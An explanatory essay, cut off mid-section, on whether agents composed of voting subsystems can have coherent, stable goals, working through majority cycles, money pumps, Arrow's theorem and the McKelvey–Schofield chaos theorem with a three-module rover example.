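# Whether agents built from competing internal subsystems can have stable, coherent goals

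## What does it mean for an agent made of parts to have a goal?

In economics and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Theories of choice usually treat an agent as having one set of aims, but many agents are divided internally. A person may want both to eat and to lose weight. A robot's software may contain one module that avoids collisions and another that cuts travel time, and a company may have several language models vote on an answer. Whether such an agent can have stable, consistent goals depends on how its parts combine. The most exact results on this come from the study of committees, elections and legislatures.

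A *subsystem* is any part of an agent that pushes its behaviour in some direction. Some subsystems, such as reflexes, do only that. Others act regularly enough that an observer can describe them as having their own preferences, and these are called *subagents*. An *aggregation rule*, such as a majority vote, a veto for each part, or a weighted sum of scores, turns the subsystems' preferences into one choice. Saying that a subsystem "votes" for a plan just means that it pushes the agent towards that plan.

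An agent's preferences form a ranking if they meet two conditions. *Completeness* means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. *Transitivity* means that if the agent likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, then it likes x at least as much as z. When both conditions hold over a finite set of outcomes, there is a *utility function* u that assigns each outcome a number so that the agent likes x at least as much as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). When outcomes are certain, only the order of the numbers matters. Expected Utility Theory ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of u, so the spacing between the numbers matters too.

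In the strict sense, then, an agent has a goal if some utility function fits its choices.

### Three modules and three plans

Suppose a rover has to reach a research station by one of three routes. The road is the safest, is fairly quick, and passes nothing new. The lake shore is the most interesting and the slowest, with moderate risk. The ravine is the fastest and most dangerous, with some unexplored ground. Three subsystems rank the routes.

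| Subsystem | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | road | shore | ravine |
| Curiosity | shore | ravine | road |
| Speed | ravine | road | shore |

Each of these rankings is complete and transitive. If the rover settles every pair by majority vote, road beats shore (caution and speed prefer it), shore beats ravine (caution and curiosity), and ravine beats road (curiosity and speed). A utility function for these choices would need u(road) > u(shore) > u(ravine) > u(road), which no numbers satisfy. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem, called a *majority cycle*, in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) uses the same pattern of rankings, with three people in place of the modules.

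Majority voting among subsystems produces cyclic preferences only when the subsystems disagree in a particular way. If three subsystems each rank three options without ties, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, and 12 of them (about 5.6 per cent) produce a cycle. The probability of a cycle is 5.6 per cent only if the rankings are random, so it may differ when a designer gives each subsystem a different objective.

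An outsider can exploit the cycle to drain the agent's battery. Suppose the outsider offers to swap one plan for another in exchange for one unit of charge per swap, which is too little to change any module's ranking of the plans.

| Offer | Modules in favour | Plan now held | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | road | 0 |
| ravine for road | curiosity, speed | ravine | 1 |
| shore for ravine | caution, curiosity | shore | 2 |
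| road for shore | caution, speed | road | 3 |

The rover is back on the road with three units less charge. Every module ranks this below the starting position, even though a majority voted for each swap. Ten rounds would use 30 units. Philosophers call an agent in this position a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a dean who charges a new professor $20 for each of three contract swaps. The professor ends up with the original contract, and the dean is $60 richer.

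The rover in the table looks only one step ahead, and Gustafsson grants that foresight defeats this version of the argument. A rover that knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards. It would accept the last swap, so taking the shore at the second step would lead to the road, three units down. Curiosity and speed both rank the ravine with one fee paid above that outcome, so the rover refuses the second swap and keeps the ravine.

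But a different sequence of offers exploits an agent that plans ahead. The outsider first offers the rover the road for a fee of one unit. The dealing ends as soon as the rover accepts an offer. If it refuses the road, the outsider offers it the shore for free. If it refuses that too, it chooses freely between the ravine and the road. The rover would choose the ravine at the last step, so the second step is in effect a choice between the shore and the ravine. It would choose the shore there, so the first step is in effect a choice between the road minus one unit and the shore. Caution and speed both favor the road despite the fee, so the rover accepts. It pays for something it could have kept for nothing, even though it knew the whole sequence beforehand. Gustafsson gives a longer sequence of the same kind in which the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

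This argument assumes that the agent chooses each step by considering only the outcomes it can still reach. It would not apply to an agent that adopted a plan at the outset and stuck to it. Gustafsson considers this approach but rejects it as an account of rational choice. For a composite agent, this is partly an engineering problem, since sticking to a plan requires some mechanism that keeps a later majority from reopening it.

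### Four properties

Writers on agency often run together four things that the rover helps to separate.

*Coherence* means that the agent's choices fit one complete and transitive ranking of outcomes. The rover lacks it.

*Stability* means that once the agent reaches an outcome, its own procedure does not replace that outcome while preferences and circumstances stay the same. The rover lacks this too, as long as anyone may propose a new plan. A designer could fix that by eliminating each plan as soon as it loses a vote and stopping when one plan is left. The final choice then stands, but it depends on the order of the votes. If road meets ravine first and the winner meets shore, shore wins, but if shore meets ravine first and the winner meets road, road wins. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) points out that stopping rules of this sort end the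 loop but may make the result arbitrary. The *agenda setter*, whoever decides which options come up and in what order, can pick the winner.

An agent is *exploitable* if someone who chooses which options to offer it, and when, can lead it to a result it ranks below one it could have had. An incoherent agent is not always exploitable. The essay *Why Subagents?* describes a committee whose members must all agree to any change. The committee leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, but an outsider still cannot charge it for a series of trades that leads back to where it started.

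*Predictability* means that an observer who knows the agent's make-up can say what it will choose from a given set of options. The rover is fully predictable, and the outsider's profit depends on that. A simpler case is a hiring rule that Bar-Hillel and Margalit take from the psychologist Amos Tversky. The rule picks the candidate with the higher IQ unless the gap is under three points, in which case it picks the one with more experience. If three candidates have IQs of 115, 117 and 119 and seven, three and no years of experience, respectively, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Anyone who knows the rule can predict each of these choices, even though no ranking of the candidates fits them all.

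People's preferences can cycle, so that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed sets of simple lotteries that they expected to produce such cycles. Cycles were the most common pattern in some of the sets, even after they allowed for the possibility that people had transitive preferences but chose with some randomness.

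An observer who does not know what parts an agent is made of is less able to predict its choices. The agent's *revealed preferences* are the ranking such an observer would infer from those choices. Someone who had seen the rover choose the road over the shore and the shore over the ravine would infer that it ranks the road highest, and would wrongly expect it to choose the road over the ravine.

### One person's criteria as voters

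The mathematician Kenneth May tested the idea that the voters might be inside a single person. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he argued that people who judge by several criteria will sometimes have circular preferences. He asked 62 college students to choose among three imaginary marriage partners. Candidate A was very intelligent, plain and well off. B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The students saw only two candidates at a time and had to pick one. A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth, so a student who chose the candidate who was better on two of the three criteria would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

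Seventeen of the 62 students made circular choices. That number alone proves little, because three random choices form a cycle a quarter of the time, so 62 students choosing at random would be expected to produce 15 or 16 cycles. The direction of the cycles is much better evidence. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report that all 17 students chose A over B, B over C and C over A. If the two directions were equally likely, the odds against all 17 going the same way would be about 65,000 to one. The shared direction is also evidence against the possibility that these students were indifferent and picked arbitrarily because May had given them no way to declare a tie.

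The other 45 students ranked the candidates without a cycle. Of these, 21 ranked them in order of intelligence, making that criterion a dictator in voting terms. The rest presumably traded one quality off against another. Majority rule among criteria therefore describes only a minority of May's subjects, in an informal experiment with hypothetical choices. May's paper concludes that utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences "even to an approximation" in many economic situations, a much broader claim than these results support.

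Choosing between options by counting the criteria each one wins can produce cyclic preferences, even if the rule requires a large majority. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine an option that outranks its rival on eleven of twelve equally important dimensions. Almost anyone would choose it, but always preferring the option that wins on eleven of the twelve can still produce a cycle when there are twelve options.

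Legal scholars have had the same argument about groups. In 1992 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle published "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'", which challenged judges who interpret statutes by asking what the legislature intended. He called legislative intent "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression" (quoted in Boudreau, McCubbins and Rodriguez, *Statutory Interpretation and the Intentional(ist) Stance*). *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler, 2017) sets out two reasons for this view. Majorities in a legislature can cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, so a statute's content may depend on who controlled the agenda. Members who vote the same way may also do so for quite different reasons.

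The linguist Timothy Grinsell replied, in a paper that Doerfler discusses, that individuals could cycle too, because a person who judges whether something is "healthy" or "nice" also combines several criteria. Nobody concludes from this that people have no intentions. His reply seems right about agents that merely could cycle, but it does not settle whether an agent that actually does cycle has intentions.

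Doerfler thinks both sides have misunderstood the issue. If a company's members have agreed to leave legal strategy to its general counsel, the company can intend to settle a lawsuit because the counsel does, even if nobody else in the firm has heard of the suit. On this view, a group's intentions come from how it delegates authority, and adding up its members' attitudes is neither necessary nor sufficient. Boudreau and colleagues require even less. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating a thing as a rational agent to make sense of what it does, whether or not it has any intention inside. This helps with prediction only as far as the thing's behaviour fits the goal attributed to it, and the rover's behaviour would not fit for long.

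### What Arrow proved, and what a designer can give up

Majority rule is only one aggregation rule, and one might hope to find a better one. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 how little room there is. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that take in only rankings, with no information about how strongly anyone prefers anything, and it applies whenever there are at least three outcomes and two or more voters. No such rule meets all five of these conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in their modern form:

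- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the result.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no individual whose strict preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the result for x against y depends only on how the individuals rank x against y.

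For a composite agent, the social ordering condition is a requirement of coherence. Arrow therefore proved that no rule of this kind can guarantee coherence for every set of subsystems while meeting the other four conditions. A particular agent may still avoid cyclic preferences. The rover, for example, would be coherent if its curiosity and caution subsystems ranked the options the same way.

Arrow described the conditions as value judgments about citizens' sovereignty and rationality. Because a rover's modules are not citizens, its designer can give up some of these conditions with little loss.

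Non-dictatorship is the obvious condition to drop. It isn't unfair for a rover's caution module to always decide, and the other modules can still break ties when caution is indifferent. But the curiosity and speed modules then have no influence whenever one option is even slightly safer. A designer could also drop unrestricted domain. Arrow wanted a rule that people could adopt before anyone knew their preferences, but a designer may know in advance which rankings the modules can produce, and may be able to rule out combinations that lead to cycles. This is much harder if the modules acquire their preferences through training.

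Giving up independence is harder to accept. Suppose the rover uses the Borda count, giving each plan two points for a first place and one for a second. All three plans then tie at three points, which still counts as a ranking. But if the caution module came to rank the ravine above the shore, the road would move ahead of the shore by three points to two, even though no module had changed how it ranks those two plans. Anyone who could influence how a module ranks the ravine could therefore change how the rover ranks the road against the shore.

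A designer could also give up social ordering and accept cycles or unranked pairs, or could step outside Arrow's framework and use strengths of preference. Arrow refused to do this for people because there seemed to be no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. That objection has less force when one engineer has set the scales of all the modules. Weak Pareto is the hardest condition to justify dropping, since an agent that violates it can end up with an outcome that all its parts rank below an available alternative, as the rover did after three swaps.

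### Outcomes as points in a space

Unlike the three named plans, options often vary by degree. Political scientists then represent each outcome as a point in a space with one dimension for each thing that can vary. A subsystem's *ideal point* is the outcome it ranks highest, and in the simplest version it ranks other outcomes lower the further they are from that point. The *status quo* is the outcome that stays in force if the subsystems don't agree to change it.

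Suppose the rover's two dimensions are its speed and the amount of unmapped ground on its route, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Caution's ideal point is (0, 0), the speed module's is (4, 0) and curiosity's is (0, 4). The status quo is (1, 1). A proposal to move to (2, 2) would double the distance from caution's ideal point, from 1.4 to 2.8, so caution votes against it. For each of the other two modules, the distance would fall from about 3.2 to 2.8, so the proposal passes by two votes to one.

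The *win set* of an outcome is the set of outcomes that a majority prefers to it. Each module prefers the points inside the circle that is centered on its ideal point and passes through (1, 1), so the win set of (1, 1) is the region where at least two of these circles overlap. Under majority rule, an outcome is stable exactly when its win set is empty, which seldom happens once outcomes can vary in two or more dimensions.

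## Why can majority rule among subsystems fail to settle on any outcome?

Majority rule reliably settles on an outcome when outcomes vary along a single line. Suppose the rover's modules disagree only about speed, measured from a default setting of 0. The caution module's preferred setting is 0, the curiosity module's is 1, and the speed module's is 4. If the rover is travelling at 3, the caution and curiosity modules vote to slow down to 1. If it is travelling at 0, the curiosity and speed modules vote to speed up to 1. At 1, two of the three modules oppose a change in either direction.

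The economist Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948. It requires *single-peaked* preferences: each subsystem has one ideal point on the line and, of two options on the same side of that point, prefers the closer one. A subsystem may weigh the two sides differently. For example, a cautious module might object more to going too fast than to going too slowly. Miller's *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (2014) shows that with such preferences and an odd number of voters, the median voter's ideal point beats every other option, and majority preferences are transitive.

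If only distance from the ideal point matters, the agent prefers x to y exactly when its median subsystem does. An observer would conclude that the rover's goal is to travel at 1. The speed module's ideal could rise from 4 to 40 without changing any of the rover's choices. With an even number of subsystems, more than one setting can be unbeaten. If the rover had a second speed module, also at 4, every setting from 1 to 4 would be unbeaten, and the rover would stay wherever in that range it started.

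Black's result is consistent with Arrow's theorem because it drops the condition that the rule must work for every combination of rankings. It doesn't cover the three routes to the research station, for example. When three options lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, no module ranks the middle option last. But each of the three routes is some module's last choice, so no order along a line makes all the rankings single-peaked.

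### Why a second dimension makes stable outcomes rare

Now let outcomes vary in two dimensions, and let each subsystem prefer whichever outcome is closer to its ideal point. A *median line* is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. With an odd number of subsystems, each direction has exactly one median line.

When the choice is limited to outcomes on a straight line through an outcome x, each subsystem most prefers the one closest to its ideal point and likes the others less the further they are from that favourite. Black's result therefore applies, so the median favourite beats every other outcome on the line. The median favourite lies where the line crosses the median line perpendicular to it, and x loses to it unless x is at that crossing. The same holds for lines through x in every direction, so x is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it.

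The economist Charles Plott described in 1967 how ideal points must be arranged for this to happen. If the number of subsystems is odd and no two share an ideal point, one ideal point must lie at x. The others must form pairs, with each pair on a straight line through x, one on either side, though not necessarily at equal distances. The central subsystem then acts as the median, and the majority ranks all outcomes exactly as that subsystem does.

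Five subsystems with ideal points at (0, 0), (3, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) meet Plott's condition, so (0, 0) is stable. If the fourth ideal point moves slightly, to (0.2, 2), the proposal (0.1, −0.005) beats (0, 0) by three votes to two. The proposal is closer than (0, 0) to the second subsystem's ideal point by about 0.1, and to the fourth's and fifth's by only about 0.0025 each, but every vote counts the same however small the voter's gain. No other outcome becomes stable in place of (0, 0).

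Plott's condition requires exact alignment. Once the fourth and fifth ideal points no longer lie on a straight line through the centre, those two subsystems would both like to move in some shared direction, and one of the remaining subsystems will join them. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, draws a similar five-voter case and contrasts it with one dimension, where there is a median however the ideal points move. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, note that the cases with a stable winner have measure zero, which means that ideal points placed at random would have zero probability of satisfying Plott's condition.

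This argument is weaker for a robot than for a legislature, because a designer doesn't have to place ideal points at random. But the designer would have to align them exactly, and retraining one module would probably undo the alignment.

With an even number of subsystems, a stable outcome in two dimensions can survive small changes in their preferences. In Saari's example, four subsystems have ideal points at the corners of a four-sided figure. The point where the diagonals cross is stable because a majority requires three of the four, and moving a corner slightly only moves the crossing. In three or more dimensions, such a small change can eliminate the stable point.

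### Three votes that leave every module worse off

Suppose the rover again has three modules, and each outcome is a pair of numbers: the rover's speed and how far it strays from mapped ground. Both are measured from default settings, so they can be negative. Caution's ideal point is (0, 0), the speed module's is (4, 1) and curiosity's is (1, 5). The three lines that each pass through two of these points are all median lines. They don't meet at a single point, so every outcome loses a majority vote to some other outcome.

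The rover starts at (1, 1), and its modules take three majority votes. The table gives each outcome's distance from each module's ideal point, so smaller numbers are better.

| Outcome | Caution | Speed | Curiosity | Modules that voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3.00 | 4.00 | (start) |
| (1.8, 1.6) | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.49 | speed, curiosity |
| (2.3, −0.5) | 2.35 | 2.27 | 5.65 | caution, speed |
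| (−2.2, 0.4) | 2.24 | 6.23 | 5.60 | caution, curiosity |

All three modules rank the final outcome below the starting one. Each vote made two modules better off, but the third often lost far more than the other two gained. The last vote moved the outcome 0.12 units closer to the caution module's ideal and 0.05 units closer to the curiosity module's, but almost four units further from the speed module's.

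We can find such a path by reflecting the rover's current outcome across a median line, such as the line through two modules' ideal points. The mirror image is as far from each module's ideal point as the current outcome is, so both modules are indifferent between the two. Any point between them on the straight line that joins them is closer to both ideal points, so both modules will vote for it over the current outcome. The first vote moved the rover one unit straight towards the line joining the ideal points of speed and curiosity. The second moved it across the line joining those of caution and speed, almost to the mirror image at (2.34, −0.56). The third moved it across the line joining those of caution and curiosity, again almost to the mirror image.

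The rover can also reach outcomes that would lose a direct vote against its starting point. Curiosity's ideal point, (1, 5), loses to (1, 1) by two votes to one. But it beats (−2.2, 0.4), because the speed module would also vote for it, reducing its own distance from 6.23 to 5.00. A fourth vote could therefore move the rover to curiosity's ideal point. Alternatively, an agenda setter could propose returning to (1, 1), which all three modules would support, and then start the loop again.

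### What McKelvey and Schofield proved

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that such paths are the normal case. He assumed that each voter prefers outcomes closer to their ideal point. He proved that if every outcome loses to some other outcome in a majority vote, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any outcome to any other, including outcomes that every voter likes less than the starting point.

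*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) replaced the assumption about distance with a much weaker one. It required only that voters' preferences vary continuously and that no two voters have the same preferences over any small region. Under these conditions, cycles can generally be expected to connect almost any two outcomes.

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) presents the proof for distance-based preferences in two dimensions as an extension of the reflection argument. The proof uses the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. When no outcome is unbeaten, the yolk has a positive radius r, and at least three median lines are tangent to it and form a triangle around its centre.

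For any outcome x, at least one of these three lines has x and the centre on the same side. Reflecting x across that line gives a point further from the centre than x. Points just short of this mirror image are also further from the centre, and they beat x. Repeating this step takes the agent as far out as one likes.

The agent can get back in a single vote, because any outcome beats every outcome that is more than 2r further from the centre. The median line perpendicular to the line between the two outcomes must touch the yolk, so it lies on the side of the midpoint that contains the outcome nearer the centre. A majority of subsystems is therefore closer to that outcome. An agenda setter can reach a chosen target by leading the agent outwards until the target beats the agent's current position, and then proposing the target.

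Because the proof constructs the path, an agenda setter can also use it to decide what to propose. In *Richard Drummond McKelvey*, a memoir of his colleague, Palfrey calls the proof a recipe for manipulating a committee.

Norman Schofield published a related theorem in 1978, and people often call the two together the McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem. Schofield assumed smooth preferences and studied continuous paths, along which the outcome changes gradually. Miller warns against treating this as the same result, because McKelvey's paths have to jump over median lines. When a gradually changing outcome reaches a median line, the majority that was pulling it there has no reason to pull it further. In two dimensions, this essentially confines gradual change to outcomes that no alternative would improve for everyone. For the three-module rover, these are the outcomes inside the triangle. If its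 settings could only change gradually, they might circulate there indefinitely, but majority voting would not move them out to (−2.2, 0.4).

This protection holds only when there are few dimensions. Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, found that stable outcomes almost never exist in two or more dimensions if the number of voters is odd, or in three or more if it is even. With an odd number of voters and at least four dimensions, a series of majority votes can lead from any outcome to any other for almost all preferences. A robot with dozens of adjustable settings would have far more than four dimensions.

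*Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model* (Banks, 1995) showed that Schofield's and McKelvey's proofs about the number of dimensions needed for instability were incorrect, and worked out the numbers their method implied. Saari later used a different approach to find exact values, and confirmed that under simple majority rule, robust stable outcomes disappear at two dimensions for odd numbers of voters and three for even numbers. He also found that some supermajority rules are slightly more stable than the earlier work had claimed. For example, if 30 of 35 voters must agree to a change, stable outcomes can survive in as many as 26 dimensions, one more than the earlier bound allowed.

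### A path exists, but an agent may not follow it

McKelvey's theorem shows that a path exists, but an agent will follow it only if something proposes the right outcomes in the right order. Proposals made at random, or by each subsystem in its own interest, could lead elsewhere, and Feld and colleagues show that paths away from the centre can require very many steps. The theorem is therefore much better evidence that an agent can be manipulated than that it will behave erratically when left alone.

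Even when a stable outcome exists, the agent may never reach it. Fiorina and Shepsle give an example with four voters and five options, where a change needs three votes. Four of the options form a cycle. The fifth ties two to two with each of them, so it can neither be replaced nor replace another option. An agent built this way would stay at the fifth option if it started there, but from any other option it could go round the cycle forever.

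The theorem also assumes that voters look only at the next change. Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, considered voters who refuse a change if a later majority might replace it with something they like less than the status quo. This would stop the rover from cycling between its three routes. Curiosity and speed both prefer the ravine to the road, but the shore would beat the ravine in the next vote. The speed module likes the shore less than the road, so it would vote against leaving the road. The other two routes are stable for the same reason.

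This kind of caution can leave every voter worse off. In another of Rubinstein's examples, three voters all prefer option b to option a, but any move away from a could lead to a later outcome that one of the move's supporters likes less than a. The voters therefore stay at a. Subsystems that look ahead in this way can avoid an endless loop but still leave the agent with an outcome they all like less than an available alternative.

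### When the theorem applies inside an agent

The same geometry applies when the ideal points all belong to one person. Feld and Grofman (1990), in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, modelled a person as having several perspectives, each with its own ideal point, and choosing between options by an internal majority vote. Such a person's preferences can cycle, though an option always wins if it is sufficiently closer to the centre than its rival. The paper is purely mathematical and does not test whether people choose this way.

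The standard version of the theorem gives every subsystem an equal vote, but unequal votes don't necessarily help. If three modules have 45, 35 and 20 per cent of the votes, any two can still outvote the third, so the rover would follow the same path as before. McKelvey's 1979 result also covers this kind of weighted voting.

More unequal voting weights can produce a stable outcome. Suppose one of five subsystems has 40 per cent of the votes and the other four have 15 per cent each. The four can outvote the largest only if they all agree. If the largest subsystem's ideal point lies in the middle of theirs, no move away from it benefits all four, so that point is a stable outcome. Unlike Plott's arrangement, this one would survive small changes in the ideal points.

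For the theorem to apply, the agent must also compare its current plan with one alternative at a time, and each subsystem must register only which of the two it prefers. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that adds up the subsystems' scores for each candidate plan and picks the plan with the highest total.

Proposals must be free, meaning that any point in the space can come up for a vote. Many agents consider only a short list of plans, or change only one setting at a time. Changing one setting at a time would have kept the three-module rover at (1, 1). With the second setting fixed at 1, the modules' preferred speeds are 0, 1 and 4, so the median is 1. With the speed fixed at 1, their preferred values for the second setting are 0, 1 and 5, so the median is again 1. Every proposal that beats (1, 1) therefore changes both settings.

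An agenda setter can rely on a planned sequence of votes only if the modules' preferences stay fixed during the voting. If the modules learn from each outcome and their ideal points shift, a crucial vote may fail. Learning still doesn't create a stable outcome, because at each moment the new ideal points will almost certainly violate Plott's condition, just as the old ones did.

Finally, the theorem assumes that subsystems act on very small differences. Feld and colleagues point out that an agenda setter has much less power over voters who won't support a proposal they only barely prefer. In the rover's second vote, the speed module stood to gain only 0.013 units. If it had ignored improvements smaller than 0.02, the proposal would have failed and the rover would have stayed at (1.8, 1.6) until someone made a better proposal.

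## How far can the outcomes wander in practice?

Legislatures mostly let their decisions stand, even though they should keep overturning them if majority rule is as unstable as the theorems suggest. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed this out in a 1981 paper, "Why So Much Stability", and political scientists have been offering explanations ever since. Some of these rely on rules about who may propose what. But majority rule also pulls outcomes towards the centre without such rules, even when every outcome would lose a vote to some other.

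### How far one vote can move the outcome

The yolk from the proof of McKelvey's theorem shows how strong this pull is. Its centre c is roughly the middle of the ideal points, and its radius r measures how far those points are from having a stable outcome. One vote can't move the outcome more than 2r further from c, which the proof relied on. The limit is tighter for short moves.

Suppose the current outcome x is at distance d from c, and someone proposes a move of length s at an angle θ to the line from x to c. The proposal can win only if it stops short of x's mirror image in the median line perpendicular to the move. Every median line touches the yolk, so this one is at most d cos θ + r from x. A winning move therefore satisfies s ≤ 2d cos θ + 2r. By the law of cosines, the square of the new distance from c is

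d² + s(s − 2d cos θ) ≤ d² + 2rs.

Grofman and Feld (1992), in *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice*, derive the 2r limit from the same geometry. They also note that with three voters the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle of ideal points.

For the rover, whose modules have ideal points at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 5), the triangle has an area of 9.5 and a perimeter of about 14.22. The radius of its inscribed circle is twice the area divided by the perimeter, or about 1.34, and the centre is near (1.72, 1.81). One vote can therefore take the rover at most 2.67 units further from the centre. Over the three votes that left every module worse off, the rover's distance from the centre went from 1.09 to 0.22, then 2.38, then 4.17. It would need at least 19 votes to get from (1, 1) to a point 50 units from the centre.

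The number of votes needed may well be higher. Feld and colleagues give an example with three ideal points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, where reaching a target slightly less than 4r from the centre takes at least three votes, although the bound would allow two. To gain the full 2r, a vote must also move the outcome straight across the yolk to the far side, so the path swings back and forth in ever longer jumps. The last jump in a 19-vote path would be almost 100 units long.

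Outcomes move away from the centre much more slowly when the size of each change is limited. The inequality above shows that a move of length s adds at most 2rs to the squared distance from the centre. If the rover could move only three units per vote, it would need at least 312 votes to get 50 units from the centre.

Even then, a single vote could bring the rover back. Grofman (1993), in *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics*, argues that anyone who notices outcomes drifting away can propose a central one, and that no sensible group would sit through so many votes. The first argument applies to an agent only if its subsystems can make proposals. The second hardly applies, since a program could hold 312 votes in less than a second.

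These bounds also assume that each subsystem's preferences depend only on distance from its ideal point. Feld and colleagues suspect that similar limits hold for more general preferences, but don't prove it.

### What changes when subsystems look ahead

An outcome x *covers* y if x beats y and also beats everything that y beats. The *uncovered set* contains every outcome that no other outcome covers. If y is uncovered, then for any other outcome x, either y beats x or y beats some z that beats x. An outcome can be at most 2r farther from c than one it beats, so those two steps can go outward by at most 4r. The uncovered set therefore lies within 4r of c, because c covers every outcome farther away. The set also excludes any outcome if all the subsystems prefer the same alternative to it.

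Covering matters when the agenda setter has to announce the full list of votes in advance. Suppose the rover is at (1, 1) and the curiosity module sets the agenda. It announces that its own ideal point, (1, 5), will face (1, 1), and the winner will face (4.8, 3.8). In a direct vote, (1, 5) would lose to (1, 1). But modules that look ahead will see that (1, 1) would lose the final vote, because speed and curiosity are both closer to (4.8, 3.8), while (1, 5) would win it with support from caution and curiosity. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between (1, 5) and (4.8, 3.8), so caution votes for (1, 5).

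This trick requires a third option that beats the status quo and loses to the target, and no such option exists if the status quo covers the target. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that longer agendas can't overcome this limit, and McKelvey showed in 1986 that the result can therefore be at most 4r further from the centre than the status quo. Modules that looked ahead along a fixed agenda would never move from (1, 1) to (−2.2, 0.4), which all three modules like less.

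Looking ahead helps only if the subsystems know the agenda and each other's preferences. If an outsider reveals one option at a time, the outcome can again follow the long path. The 4r limit is also loose for three modules. It comes to 5.3 units, while the whole triangle of ideal points lies within 3.3 units of the centre, so the limit doesn't rule out an outcome at one module's ideal point. In the example, the outcome was curiosity's ideal point.

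The limit is tighter in larger groups, and the uncovered set is usually smaller than the bound allows. Miller examined many arrangements of ideal points by computer and found that the set's boundary generally lay about 2r to 2.5r from the centre. He also notes that several other processes, including electoral competition and free bargaining over coalitions, lead to outcomes in the uncovered set.

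### Ignoring small improvements

The earlier path also depended on subsystems voting for tiny gains. Suppose instead that a subsystem supports a change only if it gains more than some amount ε, perhaps because every change takes some effort. Each supporter's ideal point must then lie at least ε/2 beyond the midpoint of the move, and so must the median line. This lowers the limit on outward movement per vote from 2r to 2r − ε. If ε is at least 2r, no vote can move the outcome outward.

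A much smaller threshold can be enough to stop the rover. Suppose each module ignores gains of less than 0.45 units. The first vote, from (1, 1) to (1.8, 1.6), still passes because speed gains 0.72 and curiosity gains 0.51. After that, no proposal can give any two modules more than about 0.40 each, so the rover stays at (1.8, 1.6). It would also have stayed at the centre of the yolk if it had started there. But this means the final outcome depends on where the rover started and which proposals came first.

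Tovey (1991) proved a general result of this kind in *The Instability of Instability*. He assumed that voters' ideal points are a random sample from a centred distribution, meaning one with less than half of its mass on the far side of any line that misses the centre. For any threshold above zero, the probability that a stable outcome exists then approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If the distribution is off-centre, the same holds for any threshold larger than its yolk radius.

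Tovey gives several reasons why voters might have such a threshold, including the effort of adapting to a new policy and limits on their ability to calculate. A computer that stores numbers to a fixed precision can't register arbitrarily small gains either, but rounding errors are far too small to stabilise an agent with three modules. Its designer would have to set a threshold deliberately, or penalise each change enough to have the same effect.

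Another approach is to exclude proposals that are too similar to the current outcome. Feld and Grofman (1996), in *Stability Induced by "No-Quibbling"*, showed that if every proposal must differ from the current outcome by more than a distance m, and m is greater than 2r, then nothing can replace an outcome within m/2 − r of the centre. With a minimum change of four units, the rover would have a safe zone about 0.66 units in radius, but the rule doesn't slow movement away from the centre when the rover is outside that zone.

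### Does adding subsystems shrink the yolk?

In simulations Miller reports, the yolk usually shrank as the number of voters rose beyond about a dozen. With several hundred voters, its radius was about a quarter of what it was in most small groups. For large groups, the radius was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so four times as many voters would halve it.

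These simulations drew ideal points at random from regular distributions. Tovey (1990) proved in *The Almost Surely Shrinking Yolk* that the yolk shrinks to a point as the sample grows if the distribution is centred, and that it doesn't for most other kinds of distribution in two or more dimensions. If a third of the subsystems have their ideal points at each corner of an equilateral triangle, the yolk's radius tends towards half the distance from the centre to a corner, however many subsystems there are. Adding copies of the rover's modules in equal numbers wouldn't shrink its yolk to a point either.

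Two opposed blocs of nearly equal size can make the yolk's location unstable. Miller describes 435 voters in two clusters, one of 218 and the other of 217, much like the parties in the US House of Representatives. The yolk is large and lies against the inner edge of the bigger cluster. If one voter moved from that cluster to the other, the yolk would move to the other side. An agent whose subsystems were split this way could change its behaviour sharply if one subsystem were slightly retrained.

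Tovey warns that his results for large populations don't apply to the small committees that make many real decisions. For the same reason, they don't apply to an agent with a handful of modules.

### What happened in laboratory committees

Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, tested the theory on five-person committees. Each committee chose a point on a two-dimensional grid, and each member's cash payment depended on the point chosen. Members could propose moving from the current point to another, and a majority vote decided. The experimenters set the payments so that in some sessions there was one point that no other could beat, while in others every point would lose to some alternative.

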